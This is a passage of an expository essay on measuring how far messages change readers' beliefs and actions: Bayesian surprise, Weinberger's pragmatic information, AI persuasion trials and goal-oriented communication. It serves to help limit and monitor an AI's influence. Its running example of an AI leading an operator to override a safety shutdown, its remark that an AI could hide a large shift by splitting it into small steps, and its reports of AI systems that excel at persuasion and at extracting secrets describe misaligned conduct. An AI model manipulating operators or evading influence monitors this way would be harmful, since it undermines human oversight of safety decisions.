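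The statistician Dennis Lindley used the average of this quantity long before it had its present name. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, wanted to compare experiments by how much each could be expected to teach. As Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, explain, Lindley treated the unknown quantity as Shannon's message and the experiment as the noisy channel. The average over all possible results is then the mutual information between the results and the unknown quantity. (For a single result, the divergence is only one of the candidates that DeWeese and Meister compared.)

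Lindley's measure is an average over possible results, so it doesn't show how much a single result can change someone's beliefs. Suppose the operator is undecided about the sensor and can run one of two tests. The first gives the wrong result one time in ten, so either result changes the operator's beliefs by 0.53 bits. The second settles the question half the time and otherwise gives no reading, so it changes them by 1 bit or not at all, for an average of 0.5 bits. Lindley's measure is slightly higher for the first test, but only the second can make the operator certain. Lindley intended the measure for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", whereas someone who wants to limit an AI's influence cares mostly about decisions.

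### Television static

The computer scientists Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi introduced the modern theory in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005). Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues retell Itti and Baldi's best example, television static, in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (2016).

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the television is broken, and that a broken television shows 10,000 pixels that are each black or white at random. The viewer turns it on and sees static. The surprisal of this first frame is about 10,010 bits, of which 10 are for getting static and 10,000 for getting this particular pattern. The viewer is now almost certain that the television is broken, and this change in belief is a Bayesian surprise of about 10 bits. The next frame is a new random pattern and has another 10,000 bits of surprisal,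 but its Bayesian surprise is almost zero.

An improbable observation can also teach an observer nothing from the start, when it is equally improbable under every hypothesis. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, give the example of a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. Every landing point is very improbable, but nobody learns anything from where the dart lands. If the AI misspells a word in a way that happens once in a million answers, whatever the state of the sensor, the misspelling adds about 20 bits of surprisal but doesn't change the operator's beliefs about the sensor.

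### Where people look

Itti and Baldi tested whether surprise attracts people's gaze. Eight people watched clips from a set of 50, which showed crowded outdoor scenes, video games, and television programs such as news and sports. The recordings, from four people per clip, contained 10,192 rapid eye movements. A computer model calculated how surprising each part of the picture was at each moment. The researchers then compared these values at the points where people looked with those at randomly chosen points.

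They did the same for five other measures. Three described a still image: how much the brightness varied within a small patch, how many edges it had, and its entropy. The other two were motion and "saliency", which picks out features that differ from their surroundings. Surprise predicted gaze best, scoring nearly 20 percent higher than saliency, the runner-up, and 60 percent higher than entropy, the best of the three still-image measures. Surprise and saliency differ for a light that keeps blinking, which continues to stand out from a static background but is surprising only for a moment.

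Over 72 percent of the eye movements went to places that were more surprising than average. The figure rose to 84 percent where all four viewers of a clip looked at the same place. Random eye movements would probably have scored below 50 percent, because only a few places in a frame were very surprising. *Of bits and wows* (Baldi and Itti, 2010) later reported a score of 0.7 for the model's predictions of gaze, compared with 0.5 for chance and 0.8 for predictions from other viewers' gaze.

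This is good evidence that surprise, in some sense, attracts attention. But the beliefs in the calculation belonged to simulated detectors of color, orientation, motion and similar features, and Itti and Baldi state that their measure leaves out the viewers' own high-level beliefs. The experiment recorded where people looked but not what they concluded. Detectors like these would respond in much the same way to "Approve" and "Reject" on the operator's screen, and a flashing advertisement beside them would produce more surprise than either word. An answer needs some attention to have any influence, but the amount it gets is weak evidence of which way it moves the reader.

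### Being surprised and changing one's mind

O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update*, looked for separate signs of surprisal and belief change. Seventeen participants moved their eyes as quickly as possible to dots that appeared around a circle. For 10 to 20 trials in a row, most dots appeared in the same region, so participants could learn where to expect the next one. Then the region moved, and the dots changed color to signal the move. A quarter of the dots were gray and appeared at random places, and participants knew that these had no bearing on later dots. A gray dot could be as unexpected as the first blue dot after a run of red ones, but only the blue dot gave participants reason to change their expectations.

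Participants seem to have used the colors as intended. Their eyes were slower to reach both kinds of unexpected dot. On the next trial after either kind, they were back to normal speed, which means they had adopted the new region after a change of color and kept the old one after a gray dot. They also looked longer at a dot that marked a new region.

In brain scans, surprisal and updating were also linked to different areas. Activity in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps to control eye movements, rose with a dot's surprisal, and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex rose with the size of the update. The pupils widened with surprisal and, slightly later, narrowed with updating. O'Reilly and colleagues had not expected the pupil result and repeated the test with 18 participants, who showed the same pattern.

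The split between brain regions is less well established than the behavioral result. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* reports that activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate followed updating in two studies but surprise in another. *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals* found signals of improbability in regions where O'Reilly and colleagues had found none. O'Reilly and colleagues also had to estimate the size of each update, because they could not observe participants' beliefs directly. They used an ideal Bayesian learner programmed to ignore gray dots.

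Still, the experiment gives reason not to infer an answer's influence from a person's reaction. An operator who hesitates over an unexpected answer may be about to dismiss it. O'Reilly and colleagues call the divergence "updating" and consider the name "Bayesian surprise" confusing. Their objection is fair, because the divergence can be large without the person feeling surprised.

### The surprisal ceiling

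Surprisal and belief change are linked if the reader updates by Bayes' rule. Let P(a) be the probability that the reader gave to receiving the answer a, and P(a|h) the probability of receiving it if h is true. Bayes' rule can be written as

p(h|a)/p(h) = P(a|h)/P(a)

Since P(a|h) can't be more than 1, the answer can't multiply the probability of any hypothesis by more than 1/P(a). Taking logarithms and averaging over the posterior gives

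S(a) = log₂ [1/P(a)] − Σ p(h|a) log₂ [1/P(a|h)]

The first term on the right is the answer's surprisal for this reader. The second is never negative, so **belief change is at most surprisal**. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (Yanagisawa and Honda, 2025) uses the same equation and calls the second term uncertainty. For the first frame of static, the surprisal of 10,010 bits is the sum of 10 bits of belief change and 10,000 bits of uncertainty about the pattern.

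The two quantities are equal when every hypothesis that the answer leaves possible had predicted that answer with certainty. Zarcone and colleagues cite a case from the linguist Roger Levy in which the hypotheses are the complete utterances a speaker might be producing. Each complete utterance determines the next word, so a word's surprisal equals the change in the listener's beliefs about the whole utterance.

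The figures in the operator example were probabilities of an action, but they can also serve as beliefs. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 1/1024 chance that the sensor is faulty, and a 0.9 chance after reading "yes". The answer has multiplied the probability by about 922. If the operator updates by Bayes' rule, they must have expected "yes" with a probability of at most

1/922 ≈ 0.0011

For this operator, the word carried at least 9.85 bits, although the AI sends it half the time. The Bayesian surprise is 8.5 bits, which is within the ceiling. (A Bayesian reader's prior must also equal the average of the possible posteriors, so "no" would have to lower the probability at least a little instead of leaving it at 1/1024.)

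Now suppose the operator knows that the AI says "yes" half the time. The ceiling falls to one bit, and "yes" can at most double the probability of a fault, from 1/1024 to 1/512. If only one sensor in 1,024 is faulty and the AI says "yes" to half of all requests, nearly every "yes" must be wrong. For a Bayesian reader who knows how often the AI gives each answer, restricting it to two equally frequent answers limits how far an answer can change beliefs. The operator in the earlier example is so easy to influence because they badly misjudged how often the AI says "yes".

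The ceiling applies only to readers who follow Bayes' rule. If an operator is certain that the AI will say "yes", the surprisal is zero and the answer should not change the operator's beliefs. But people do give in to requests they expected, and an operator who resisted the AI's first 99 "yes" answers might accept the hundredth.

### Direction and hypotheses

Measures of belief change depend on the direction of the divergence. Itti and Baldi use the usual direction, which averages over the posterior, as in the formula above. Yanagisawa and Honda also use the reverse, which averages over the prior, and treat the two as separate gains in information. The choice matters most when a reader becomes nearly certain. If an undecided reader becomes 99.9 percent sure, the usual direction gives 0.99 bits and the reverse gives 3.98. If the reader becomes completely certain, the usual direction gives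 1 bit and the reverse is infinite, so the surprisal ceiling holds only for the usual direction.

Yanagisawa and Honda also examined how belief change depends on the gap between an observation and what the reader expected. In a standard model with bell-shaped probability curves, both divergences grow without limit as the gap widens. When they added a small constant chance that any observation is noise, both divergences rose to a peak and then fell. This result is mathematical, not experimental, but it fits common sense. An operator who expects a tank to be at 75 degrees may revise that estimate if the AI reports 80, but will probably ignore a report of 8,000.

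The set of hypotheses matters even more. In an example from Zarcone and colleagues, a viewer who turns on the television and finds the BBC instead of CNN revises some beliefs, but one who doesn't understand English and groups both as "channels I don't understand" revises almost none. At the plant, if the set includes the state of the control-room clock, a report about the clock could produce as much Bayesian surprise as a report about the sensor, even though the clock report doesn't change what the operator does.

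A reader can also have beliefs about a general rate or about the next case, and an answer may change one more than the other. Suppose the operator thinks a certain model of sensor is equally likely to have a failure rate of 10 percent or 90 percent, and the AI correctly says 10 percent. The operator's beliefs about the failure rate change by 1 bit. Their probability that the next sensor will fail drops from 50 to 10 percent, a change of only 0.53 bits. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that, on average, a reader never learns more from data about the next outcome than about the underlying rate, provided the rate is the only link between the data and that outcome. In common statistical models, the reader learns far less about the outcome. O'Reilly and colleagues calculated their divergence over predictions of where the next dot would appear, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those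 of Itti and Baldi.

Wang and colleagues criticize Bayesian surprise because it makes experienced observers "stubborn". Baldi and Itti found that surprise falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples already seen. Wang and colleagues give the example of the J particle, which lived unusually long for its kind. Observing one would hardly have changed physicists' beliefs about the typical lifetimes of particles. The problem seems to be mostly the choice of hypotheses, since the same observation would greatly change the probability that a new kind of particle exists. One proposed remedy calculates the update as if the observer had started with no opinion. That may help a machine notice anomalies, but it would misstate an answer's influence on an operator who already has an opinion.

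### Asking readers what they believe

All of these calculations require measuring the reader's probabilities. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) does this with a language model as the reader. Its system proposes hypotheses about a dataset, writes and runs code to test them, and looks for results that change the model's beliefs. It asks the model whether a hypothesis is true 30 times before showing it the result and 30 times after. It converts each set of counts into a probability distribution over how well supported the hypothesis is, and originally scored the result by the divergence between the two distributions.

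When the system searched for discoveries by comparing beliefs before and after, people with advanced degrees in science and engineering judged 67 percent of them surprising. When it instead searched for results that the model labeled surprising, the figure was 11 percent.

In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the divergence with the change in the model's average belief, which they considered sufficient and easier to interpret. For example, suppose 15 of the model's 30 replies are "true" before it is given the result, and all 30 are "true" afterwards. Their method combines both sets of replies, so the average belief rises from 0.5 to 0.74.

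| Measure of the same change | 30 questions | 150 questions, same proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average belief | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Divergence over "true" and "false" | 0.18 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Divergence over degrees of support | 6.3 bits | 31 bits |

Asking five times as many questions makes the original measure about five times as large, although the model hasn't become any easier to persuade.

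The answer options also affect the result. Agarwal and colleagues found that a choice between "true" and "false" overstated the model's confidence, so they offered five options from "definitely false" to "definitely true". They also let the model decline to comment, because a reader who knows nothing about a claim differs from one who has seen strong evidence on both sides.

Their tests also suggest that language models are poor at Bayesian updating. GPT-4o started with an average belief of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After the researchers showed it 25 facts in favor and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51, about what the new evidence would give without a prior. Agarwal and colleagues' method of combining the prior with the new evidence gave 0.74. If a machine reader gives its prior so little weight, the surprisal ceiling may not hold for it.

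A divergence also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish an answer that makes an override seem wiser from one that makes it seem more dangerous. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses a signed measure to study how context changes what language models expect. If a story calls Mary a surprising person, people find it easier to read that she dug a hole with a fork than with a shovel. The researchers had models rate from 0 to 100 how much they expected each word, with and without the description of Mary. They calculated the average distance the ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other, and made it negative if the description lowered the average rating.

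The models still assigned lower surprisal to ordinary words such as "shovel" after reading that Mary was surprising. Reasoning models did show the human preference for "fork" on the signed measure when the context was this explicit. Part of that contrast may arise because the signed measure compares changes in ratings, not the ratings themselves. If the rating for "fork" rises from 10 to 40 and the rating for "shovel" falls from 90 to 70, the signed measure favors "fork" by 50 points, even though "shovel" still has the higher rating.

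In long conversations, the change in average belief has an advantage over divergence as a basis for limiting an AI's influence. In the earlier example, where ten misleading answers each halved the operator's odds that the sensor was working, the divergences summed to only 0.24 bits. The changes in belief sum to 0.499, the whole distance from 0.5 to about 0.001, so an AI can't hide a large shift by splitting it into small steps.

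The absolute change in probability treats rare and common possibilities alike. An answer that raises the operator's probability of a fault from 1/1024 to 5 percent and one that raises it from 50 to 54.9 percent both produce a change of 0.049. But the first answer makes the fault seem about 50 times as likely, and its divergence is roughly 30 times that of the second. If the danger is that readers will start to take a remote possibility seriously, the divergence is the better measure.

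## Change in the reader's actions: pragmatic information

An operator who becomes almost sure that the sensor is faulty may still let the shutdown go ahead, perhaps because the plant's rules demand near certainty. Another operator may override it after only a slight change in belief. Measures of belief change would rank the first operator as more influenced. Pragmatic information is meant to measure the effect on the decision instead, although its main proponent has recently returned in part to measuring beliefs.

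### Readiness, choice and novelty

Adams's *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* traces an early form of the idea to the British scientist Donald MacKay, who in 1969 defined a message's meaning as its "selective function on the range of your conditional readiness." Conditional readiness is what you are prepared to do if various things happen. An operator who learns the location of the emergency exit does nothing different that day, but would run a different way in a fire. MacKay's definition counts this change, but a measure of the operator's actual conduct would miss it unless there was a fire.

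Adams objects that MacKay leaves out the kind of meaning that lets a message be false. This omission matters less for measuring influence, since a false shout of "smoke" can still make people leave a building.

In *Towards a Behavioral Theory of Communication* (1958), the management scientist Russell Ackoff described a person facing a decision by their objectives, how much they value each one, the available courses of action, how well each action serves each objective, and how likely they are to choose each action. The amount of information in this "purposeful state" depends on the probabilities of choice. A message's information is the amount after the message minus the amount before it.

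*Towards a Behavioral Theory of Communication* also defines amounts of instruction, which depend on how well the available actions work, and of motivation, which depend on how much the person values the objectives. The AI could tell the operator that the sensor is faulty, explain a quicker way to override the shutdown, or emphasize what a shutdown costs. Any of these might lead to an override, and an investigator would want to know which one did. But if each amount depends only on how evenly the probabilities are spread over the actions, subtracting one amount from another can miss a complete reversal of those probabilities, just as the entropy difference can.

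In 1972 Ernst Ulrich and Christine von Weizsäcker added that a message's pragmatic information should fall to zero if the message only confirms what the reader already knows, or if it is completely novel (beim Graben, 2024, *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal*). At the plant, "An alarm is sounding" would tell operators only what they already know, and "Hyväksy", Finnish for "Approve", would be completely novel to most of them. Neither message would lead to an override.

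One later proposal multiplies novelty by confirmation. If novelty is the surprisal of an event with probability p, and confirmation is p itself, the product is −p log₂ p. This has the right shape, since it is zero at both extremes and peaks at about 0.53 bits when p is 0.37. But it would assign half a bit to the AI's "yes" for any reader who knew how often the AI gave that answer, whether or not the reader acted on it. For a study of how people enjoy music, beim Graben instead uses the divergence between a listener's beliefs before and after hearing something.

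The claim about extremes is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it has exceptions at both ends. Seven random letters would make the operator report a fault, even though nobody could understand them. A familiar message can serve as a reminder. An operator who knows that the sensor has failed twice this year might act on that fact only when the AI mentions it.

### Weinberger's definition

Let q(i) be the probability of outcome i before the reader receives a message m, and p(i|m) the probability afterwards. In Weinberger's theory, the pragmatic information of the message is the divergence between them, D(p_m‖q). For a set of messages M, in which message m comes with probability φ(m), it is the average:

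Φ = Σ φ(m) D(p_m‖q)

The plant operator has two possible outcomes, overriding the shutdown or letting it run. "Yes" raises the probability of an override from 1/1024 to 0.9, so its pragmatic information is

0.9 log₂ [0.9/(1/1024)] + 0.1 log₂ [0.1/(1023/1024)] = 8.86 − 0.33 = 8.53 bits

"No" leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it has zero bits. The AI gives each answer half the time, so the average is 4.27 bits.

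Weinberger justifies the average as the long-run amount of information per message in a series of decisions, but assumes that the reader starts each decision with the same prior. A real operator would learn from experience with the AI, so the 4.27 bits describe a succession of new operators, each making one decision, better than one operator making many.

The interpretation in terms of codes also applies to the plant. Suppose the plant logs the operator's decisions as compactly as possible. A code designed for one override in 1,024 alarms uses 10 bits for each override and almost none for each ordinary shutdown. If the AI now answers "yes" at every alarm, nine entries in ten are overrides, and this code uses about 9.0 bits per entry. A code designed for the new behavior uses only 0.47. The difference is the 8.53 bits of pragmatic information. The saving appears only when the log encodes many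 decisions together, because encoding a single yes-or-no decision by itself takes at least one bit.

The reader's prior limits how much pragmatic information a message can have. The operator would otherwise override once in 1,024 alarms, so a message can have at most 10 bits about the override, and only if it makes an override certain. For an operator who was equally likely to override or not, the maximum is one bit, even for a 300-page report. Messages that leave no doubt about the outcome are called "pragmatically definitive". If "yes" made an override certain and "no" ruled it out, the average would be 5.0 bits. If both answers made an override certain, the average would be 10 bits.

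The formula also requires every outcome to have a positive probability beforehand. Weinberger, in *A Theory of Pragmatic Information and Its Application to the Quasi-species Model*, acknowledges that messages in this theory can only make existing possibilities more or less likely, not add new ones. This is a limitation for advice from an AI. If the AI told the operator about a bypass switch the operator had never heard of, the prior probability of using the switch would be zero and the divergence infinite. Giving the switch a tiny prior would avoid this, but the result would then depend heavily on the value chosen.

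### Beliefs about what, exactly?

That 2002 paper used the probabilities of the reader's actions. The reader could be a machine, an animal, a person or a group, as long as it acted on what it received. The author had once programmed the Space Shuttle's guidance, navigation and control system, in which the flight control system was such a reader. It received messages from the guidance and navigation systems and moved the rudder and flaps.

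The two 2026 papers define pragmatic information over a variable that informs the decision, such as whether the sensor is faulty. This makes it essentially Bayesian surprise restricted to hypotheses that matter for the decision, and Weinberger notes that Baldi and Itti's formula is nearly the same. The restriction is useful because it excludes hypotheses about the control-room clock. But some passages in the same papers refer to changes in the probabilities of the decisions themselves, which can differ enormously from changes in the probabilities of the variable.

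The main example in Weinberger's August 2026 paper is a slot machine that costs $1 to play and pays out $2 with a fixed but unknown probability. The player can look at earlier results before deciding whether to play. If the machine has paid out w times in T plays, the player estimates the chance of a payout as

(w + 1)/(T + 2)

This formula is Laplace's rule of succession. With no results, the estimate is 1/2. A single win raises it to 2/3, a divergence of 0.082 bits. After 50 wins in 100 plays, the estimate is again 1/2, but another win raises it only to 0.505, a divergence of 0.00007 bits. If the machine really pays out half the time, the entropy of each play is always one bit. Much of the Shannon information in a long list of results therefore does almost nothing to improve the player's estimate.

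Yet that last tiny change could decide whether the player plays, because the game breaks even on average at a payout chance of 0.5 and earns the player a small profit at 0.505. The example's variable is whether the machine pays out, not the player's decision. Weinberger observes that results have more pragmatic information when the payout chance is near 1/2, and says this is because the decision is less obvious there. After 100 plays, however, the difference is slight. The next result provides an average of 0.00007 bits for a machine that has paid out half the time and 0.00006 bits for one that has paid out nine times in ten, even though no single result would change a sensible player's mind about the second machine.

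The same thing can happen at the plant. Suppose the operator intends to override the shutdown only if they are at least 95 percent sure that the sensor is faulty, but does the opposite of what they intend once in 1,024 times.

| Operator's confidence that the sensor is faulty | Divergence over beliefs | Divergence over actions |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 94 to 96 percent | 0.006 bits | 9.98 bits |
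| Rises from 1 to 90 percent | 5.51 bits | 0 bits |

The smaller change in belief crosses the threshold, so the operator goes from almost never overriding to almost always overriding. The larger change does not reach the threshold and does not affect what the operator does.

The first row doesn't contradict the theorem in the September 2026 paper. Weinberger proves that describing the outcomes in finer detail never lowers the pragmatic information, but this applies only if each coarse outcome is a group of finer ones. "The operator overrides" isn't a group of states of the plant, because the operator's choice depends on how confident they are, and confidence can change while the sensor stays the same. The theorem therefore doesn't require a measure over states of the plant to be at least as large as one over actions. The two measures agree for an operator whose probability of overriding always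 equals their confidence in the fault. That would be a strange policy, since an operator who was 30 percent sure would override three times in ten.

The version over actions seems better for limiting an AI's influence, because the damage comes from an override. Its weakness is that it misses changes in readiness, in MacKay's sense, that don't change the action. Suppose one answer raises the operator's confidence from 1 to 90 percent, and a second raises it from 90 to 96. The first has zero bits over actions and the second has nearly ten, although the first accounts for most of the change in confidence. Someone monitoring a long conversation would probably want to track both beliefs and actions.

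### Why entropy is not always an upper limit

Weinberger proves that the pragmatic information of a set of messages has two parts:

Φ = I(M;Ω) + D(p̄‖q)

The first part is the mutual information between the messages and the outcomes. In the second part, p̄ is the average of the posteriors, weighted by how often each message occurs. The split follows because the ratio p(i|m)/q(i) equals p(i|m)/p̄(i) multiplied by p̄(i)/q(i). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and averaging each term gives one of the two parts.

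For the operator, the average probability of an override is about 0.45, and the parts are as follows:

| Part | What it measures at the plant | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | How much the operator's action depends on which answer the AI gives | 0.75 |
| Divergence of the average posterior from the prior | How far the AI shifts the overall rate of overrides | 3.51 |
| Total (the parts differ slightly because of rounding) | | 4.27 |

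The mutual information can't exceed the answer's entropy of one bit, but the second part can, and it makes up most of the total. If an AI always said "yes", its answers would have zero entropy, but each would still have 8.53 bits of pragmatic information, all from the second part.

Pragmatic information equals mutual information only if the average of the posteriors equals the prior. Weinberger's 2002 paper treated the two as equal, and since mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the messages, it included a lemma that entropy is always an upper limit on pragmatic information. *Pragmatic Information and Gaian Development* (Weinberger, 2006) also treated them as equal and repeated the lemma. A footnote in Weinberger's August 2026 paper corrects this mistake. The 2002 paper also gives a maximum set by the reader's prior, which doesn't depend on the mistake.

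The correction also affects the Weizsäckers' claim. Weinberger had used the entropy lemma to argue that pragmatic information vanishes for messages that only confirm what the reader knows, since the entropy of such messages falls to zero. But the AI that always says "yes" is completely predictable, so its answers have zero entropy, and it still has a large effect. The claim is certain to hold only if "confirmation" means that the reader's probabilities don't change, which makes it true by definition. For completely novel messages, the 2002 paper proved only that pragmatic information has a fixed limit in general. That limit is zero in one special case, a process whose past doesn't help to predict its future.

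The old lemma holds for the beliefs of a reader who correctly anticipates the messages and their effects, because that reader's posteriors average out to the prior. Entropy is therefore a safe limit on an AI's influence over such a reader's beliefs, but not over their actions.

Suppose the operator is 50 percent sure that the sensor is faulty, overrides only if at least 95 percent sure, and knows that the AI is always right. The AI answers "faulty" half the time. The operator becomes certain either way, so the average change in belief is one bit, the same as the entropy of the answer. But the operator would almost never override without an answer, and does so half the time with one. If the operator again slips once in 1,024 times, the answers have an average of 4.99 bits of pragmatic information over actions. This doesn't require the operator to misjudge the AI or the AI to mislead anyone,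 because the operator does nothing by default and the AI gives them enough confidence to act.

Entropy can also be far larger than pragmatic information. If the AI picked at random from 1,024 ways of wording "yes", the entropy of its answers would rise from 1 bit to 6, but the operator's actions wouldn't change. Weinberger groups messages by the reader's response, so "Approve" and "The sensor is faulty" belong together if the operator responds to both in the same way, even though their meanings differ. Differences between messages in the same group add entropy but no pragmatic information.

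The amounts for separate messages don't always add up to their joint amount, either. In an example from the August paper, a reader is initially equally likely to choose either of two options. The reader then receives two independent messages, each "1" or "0", and picks the first option only if both are "1". The first message is "1" half the time and the second a quarter of the time. By itself, the second message has an average of 0.75 bits, because a "0" determines the choice and a "1" leaves both options equally likely. Once the reader also has the first message, the average is 1 bit, because the choice is then certain. Weinberger concludes that one message can provide a context that makes another more informative. Testing an AI's answers one at a time could therefore understate their combined effect.

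### Changed conduct in software agents

To apply any of these formulas, researchers must estimate what readers do with and without an answer. This is easiest when the reader is a program, because researchers can calculate the probability of each of its actions under different messages.

In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained software agents in simulated games with shared resources and gave them extra reward for influencing each other. In one version, where agents influenced each other by sending messages, the extra reward was the divergence between another agent's action probabilities after the actual message and the average of those probabilities over the messages the sender might have sent. The extra reward improved coordination among the agents.

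This measure captures only the mutual information because it compares each answer with the sender's average message instead of with silence. At the plant, it would give "yes" 0.65 bits and "no" 0.85 bits, because the operator overrides in 45 percent of alarms on average and "no" departs further from that average. "No" would therefore count as more influential, even though the operator does exactly what they would have done without the AI.

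In 2019, Ryan Lowe and colleagues warned that messages can look meaningful without affecting anyone. In simple games, they found that an agent's messages could match its own later actions while the other agent ignored them. They recommended changing the messages and checking whether the receiver's behavior changed too, as a way to tell whether communication had emerged at all. The lesson applies equally well to people reading an AI's answers.

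### Changed conduct in people

Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, defines influence as convincing people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't have. Researchers can't observe how the same person would have responded to a different message, so they use a control group to estimate it.

If 90 percent of operators override after reading "yes", the pragmatic information might be 8.53 bits or zero, depending on how many would have overridden anyway. Comparing operators who asked the AI with those who didn't could easily mislead, because those who asked may already have suspected the sensor. Comparing the same operators before and after the answer could also mislead, because something else, such as a second alarm, may have changed in the meantime. Randomly choosing which operators get an answer avoids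 both problems, provided the groups are large enough.

Gausen considers randomized trials the gold standard. Automated tests with a simulated user are cheaper and can show whether a model tries to persuade, but not how well its arguments work on people. Their effect depends on who the person is, what they already thought, how long the exchange lasts and where it happens.

The institute's persuasion study had 77,000 participants, and Gausen reports effects of 12 to 16 percentage points for frontier models. Larger models were more persuasive, but further training could bring small, openly available models up to the frontier level. The effects were on people's stated political opinions, so they don't directly show how much anyone's actions changed.

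In bits, even large effects of this kind look small. If the share of people who choose an option rises from 50 to 60 percent, the divergence is

0.6 log₂ (0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂ (0.4/0.5) = 0.029 bits

A rise of 12 to 16 percentage points from 50 percent gives 0.04 to 0.08 bits. A ten-point rise from 1/1024 would give 0.54 bits, more than eighteen times as much as a ten-point rise from 50 percent. Divergence responds much more strongly when an unlikely action becomes more likely than when an even choice shifts by the same amount.

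A shift in an even choice can still matter a great deal. Moving one person from 50 to 60 percent gives about 0.029 bits, so moving a million people who decide independently gives about 29,000 bits in total. If they are voting in an election that would otherwise be a toss-up, the shift practically decides the result, but it has at most one bit of pragmatic information about who wins. The amount therefore depends on whether the outcome measured is one person's vote, everyone's votes or the winner.

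Some trials come closer to measuring conduct. In another of the institute's studies, 16,000 people played deception games with an AI partner and had an incentive to keep information secret from it. Gausen describes the AI systems as superhuman at getting people to reveal that information. A third study followed 3,500 people for a month as they talked with AI systems that sought a relationship with them to varying degrees. People sought out more AI companionship even while they enjoyed it less, so a survey that asked only how much they liked the AI would have wrongly suggested that they were seeking it out less.

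Trials usually report averages for a group, which can hide large effects on a few people. Suppose half of all operators would override with or without the AI, 40 percent would almost never override either way, and the AI raises the remaining 10 percent's probability of overriding from 1/1024 to 0.9. The average pragmatic information per operator is 0.85 bits. But the overall rate of overrides rises only from about 50 to 59 percent, and the divergence between those two rates is 0.02 bits. Because divergence is convex, which is among the theorems Weinberger lists, the figure from group rates is never higher than the average of the individual figures. Group rates therefore give a lower limit on how much an AI influences the people in the group, and the true figure can be many times higher.

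### Rare actions

The priors that allow the most pragmatic information are the hardest to estimate. If operators override once in 1,024 alarms without the AI, a control group of 1,000 alarms has a 38 percent chance of containing no overrides. Using zero as the prior would make the pragmatic information of "yes" infinite.

Laplace's rule avoids an infinite result, but in a small trial the result mostly reflects the size of the control group. With no overrides in 100 control alarms, the rule gives a prior of 1/102, and the pragmatic information of "yes" is 5.5 bits. With none in 1,000, the prior is 1/1,002 and the information is 8.5 bits.

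It is also hard to detect that an AI has made a rare action more common. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial needs about 400 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent. To detect a doubling from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024, it needs about 24,000 in each group. That is about 48,000 in total, nearly two-thirds as many people as took part in the persuasion study. The doubling has only about 0.0005 bits of pragmatic information, but if the rare action is a safety shutdown, it could matter more than a ten-point change in an opinion poll.

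The plant can hardly run a trial with real emergencies, so it would have to use a simulator, which can easily produce thousands of alarms. But operators may override more readily when they know nothing can explode, so the rates in both groups could differ from those in the real control room.

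## Measures of effect in communications engineering

Engineers who connect sensors to automatic controllers rarely need trials on people, because the receiver is a machine whose rules they wrote and can simulate as often as they like. They can therefore design a link for what the controller does with each message (Weaver's Level C) as well as for accurate transmission.

Wireless capacity and battery power are limited, and many accurate messages have no effect. The usual measures of reliable and efficient communication don't distinguish packets of data by the value of their contents, as Fountoulakis, Pappas and Kountouris (2023) point out in *Goal-oriented Policies for Cost of Actuation Error Minimization in Wireless Autonomous Systems*. Under these measures, a packet reporting that a tank is still at its normal temperature counts as much as one reporting that it has started to overheat. *Effective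 Communication with Dynamic Feature Compression* (2024) describes a remote-control system in which the sender varies how finely it compresses each observation. Adapting the compression to the control task significantly improved control without increasing the number of bits sent.

### One system from sensor to score

Talli, Santi and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Communication for Remote Control of Finite-State Markov Processes*, analyze a system with two parts, an encoder and a decoder. At the plant, the encoder could be a sensor that knows whether a tank is normal or hot, and the decoder could be a controller that opens or closes a cooling valve. At each time step, the sensor either sends the exact state of the tank or stays silent. The controller then sets the valve, which affects the tank's next state. The designers choose rules for both parts that maximize the average value of

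Σ γᵗ (rₜ − β cₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward for the system's performance at step t, and cₜ is 1 if the sensor sends a message and 0 if it doesn't. β is the penalty for each message, and γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight.

Suppose each step with the right valve setting adds 1 to the reward, each message subtracts 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The tank overheats and will stay hot for four steps. If the controller would otherwise leave the valve closed the whole time, a message now adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44 and subtracts 0.5. If the tank hasn't changed, a message still subtracts 0.5 but adds nothing.

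The sensor should therefore send nothing most of the time, and the controller can use the absence of a message as information. If the sensor reports every change, no message means the tank hasn't changed. Talli and colleagues call this implicit information. In a simpler design, the controller chooses when to request a reading, so a step without one provides no new information. Talli and colleagues prove that this design limits how well the system can perform.

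Letting the sensor decide whether to transmit makes the best rules harder to find. The sensor's best rule depends on how the controller interprets silence, which in turn depends on the sensor's rule. The method that is sure to get close to the best pair of rules takes exponential time. A faster method improves the two rules in turn, but it can get stuck at a pair that can't be improved by changing only one rule. In simulations, the fast methods performed well when the task was to control the process, but much worse when it was only to estimate the state.

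### The main metrics

Measures of semantic similarity compare the meaning of the sentence sent with that of the sentence received. A typical one uses a language model to turn each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. A good paraphrase scores high, but so can a disastrous error, as Hoche and colleagues found with sentences that contradicted each other on the key fact.

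Task accuracy per transmitted bit divides the receiver's performance by the amount of data sent to it. Suppose one 100-bit reading raises a controller's share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points, while five other readings of the same size raise it by 8 points in total. The single reading improves accuracy about six times as much per bit.

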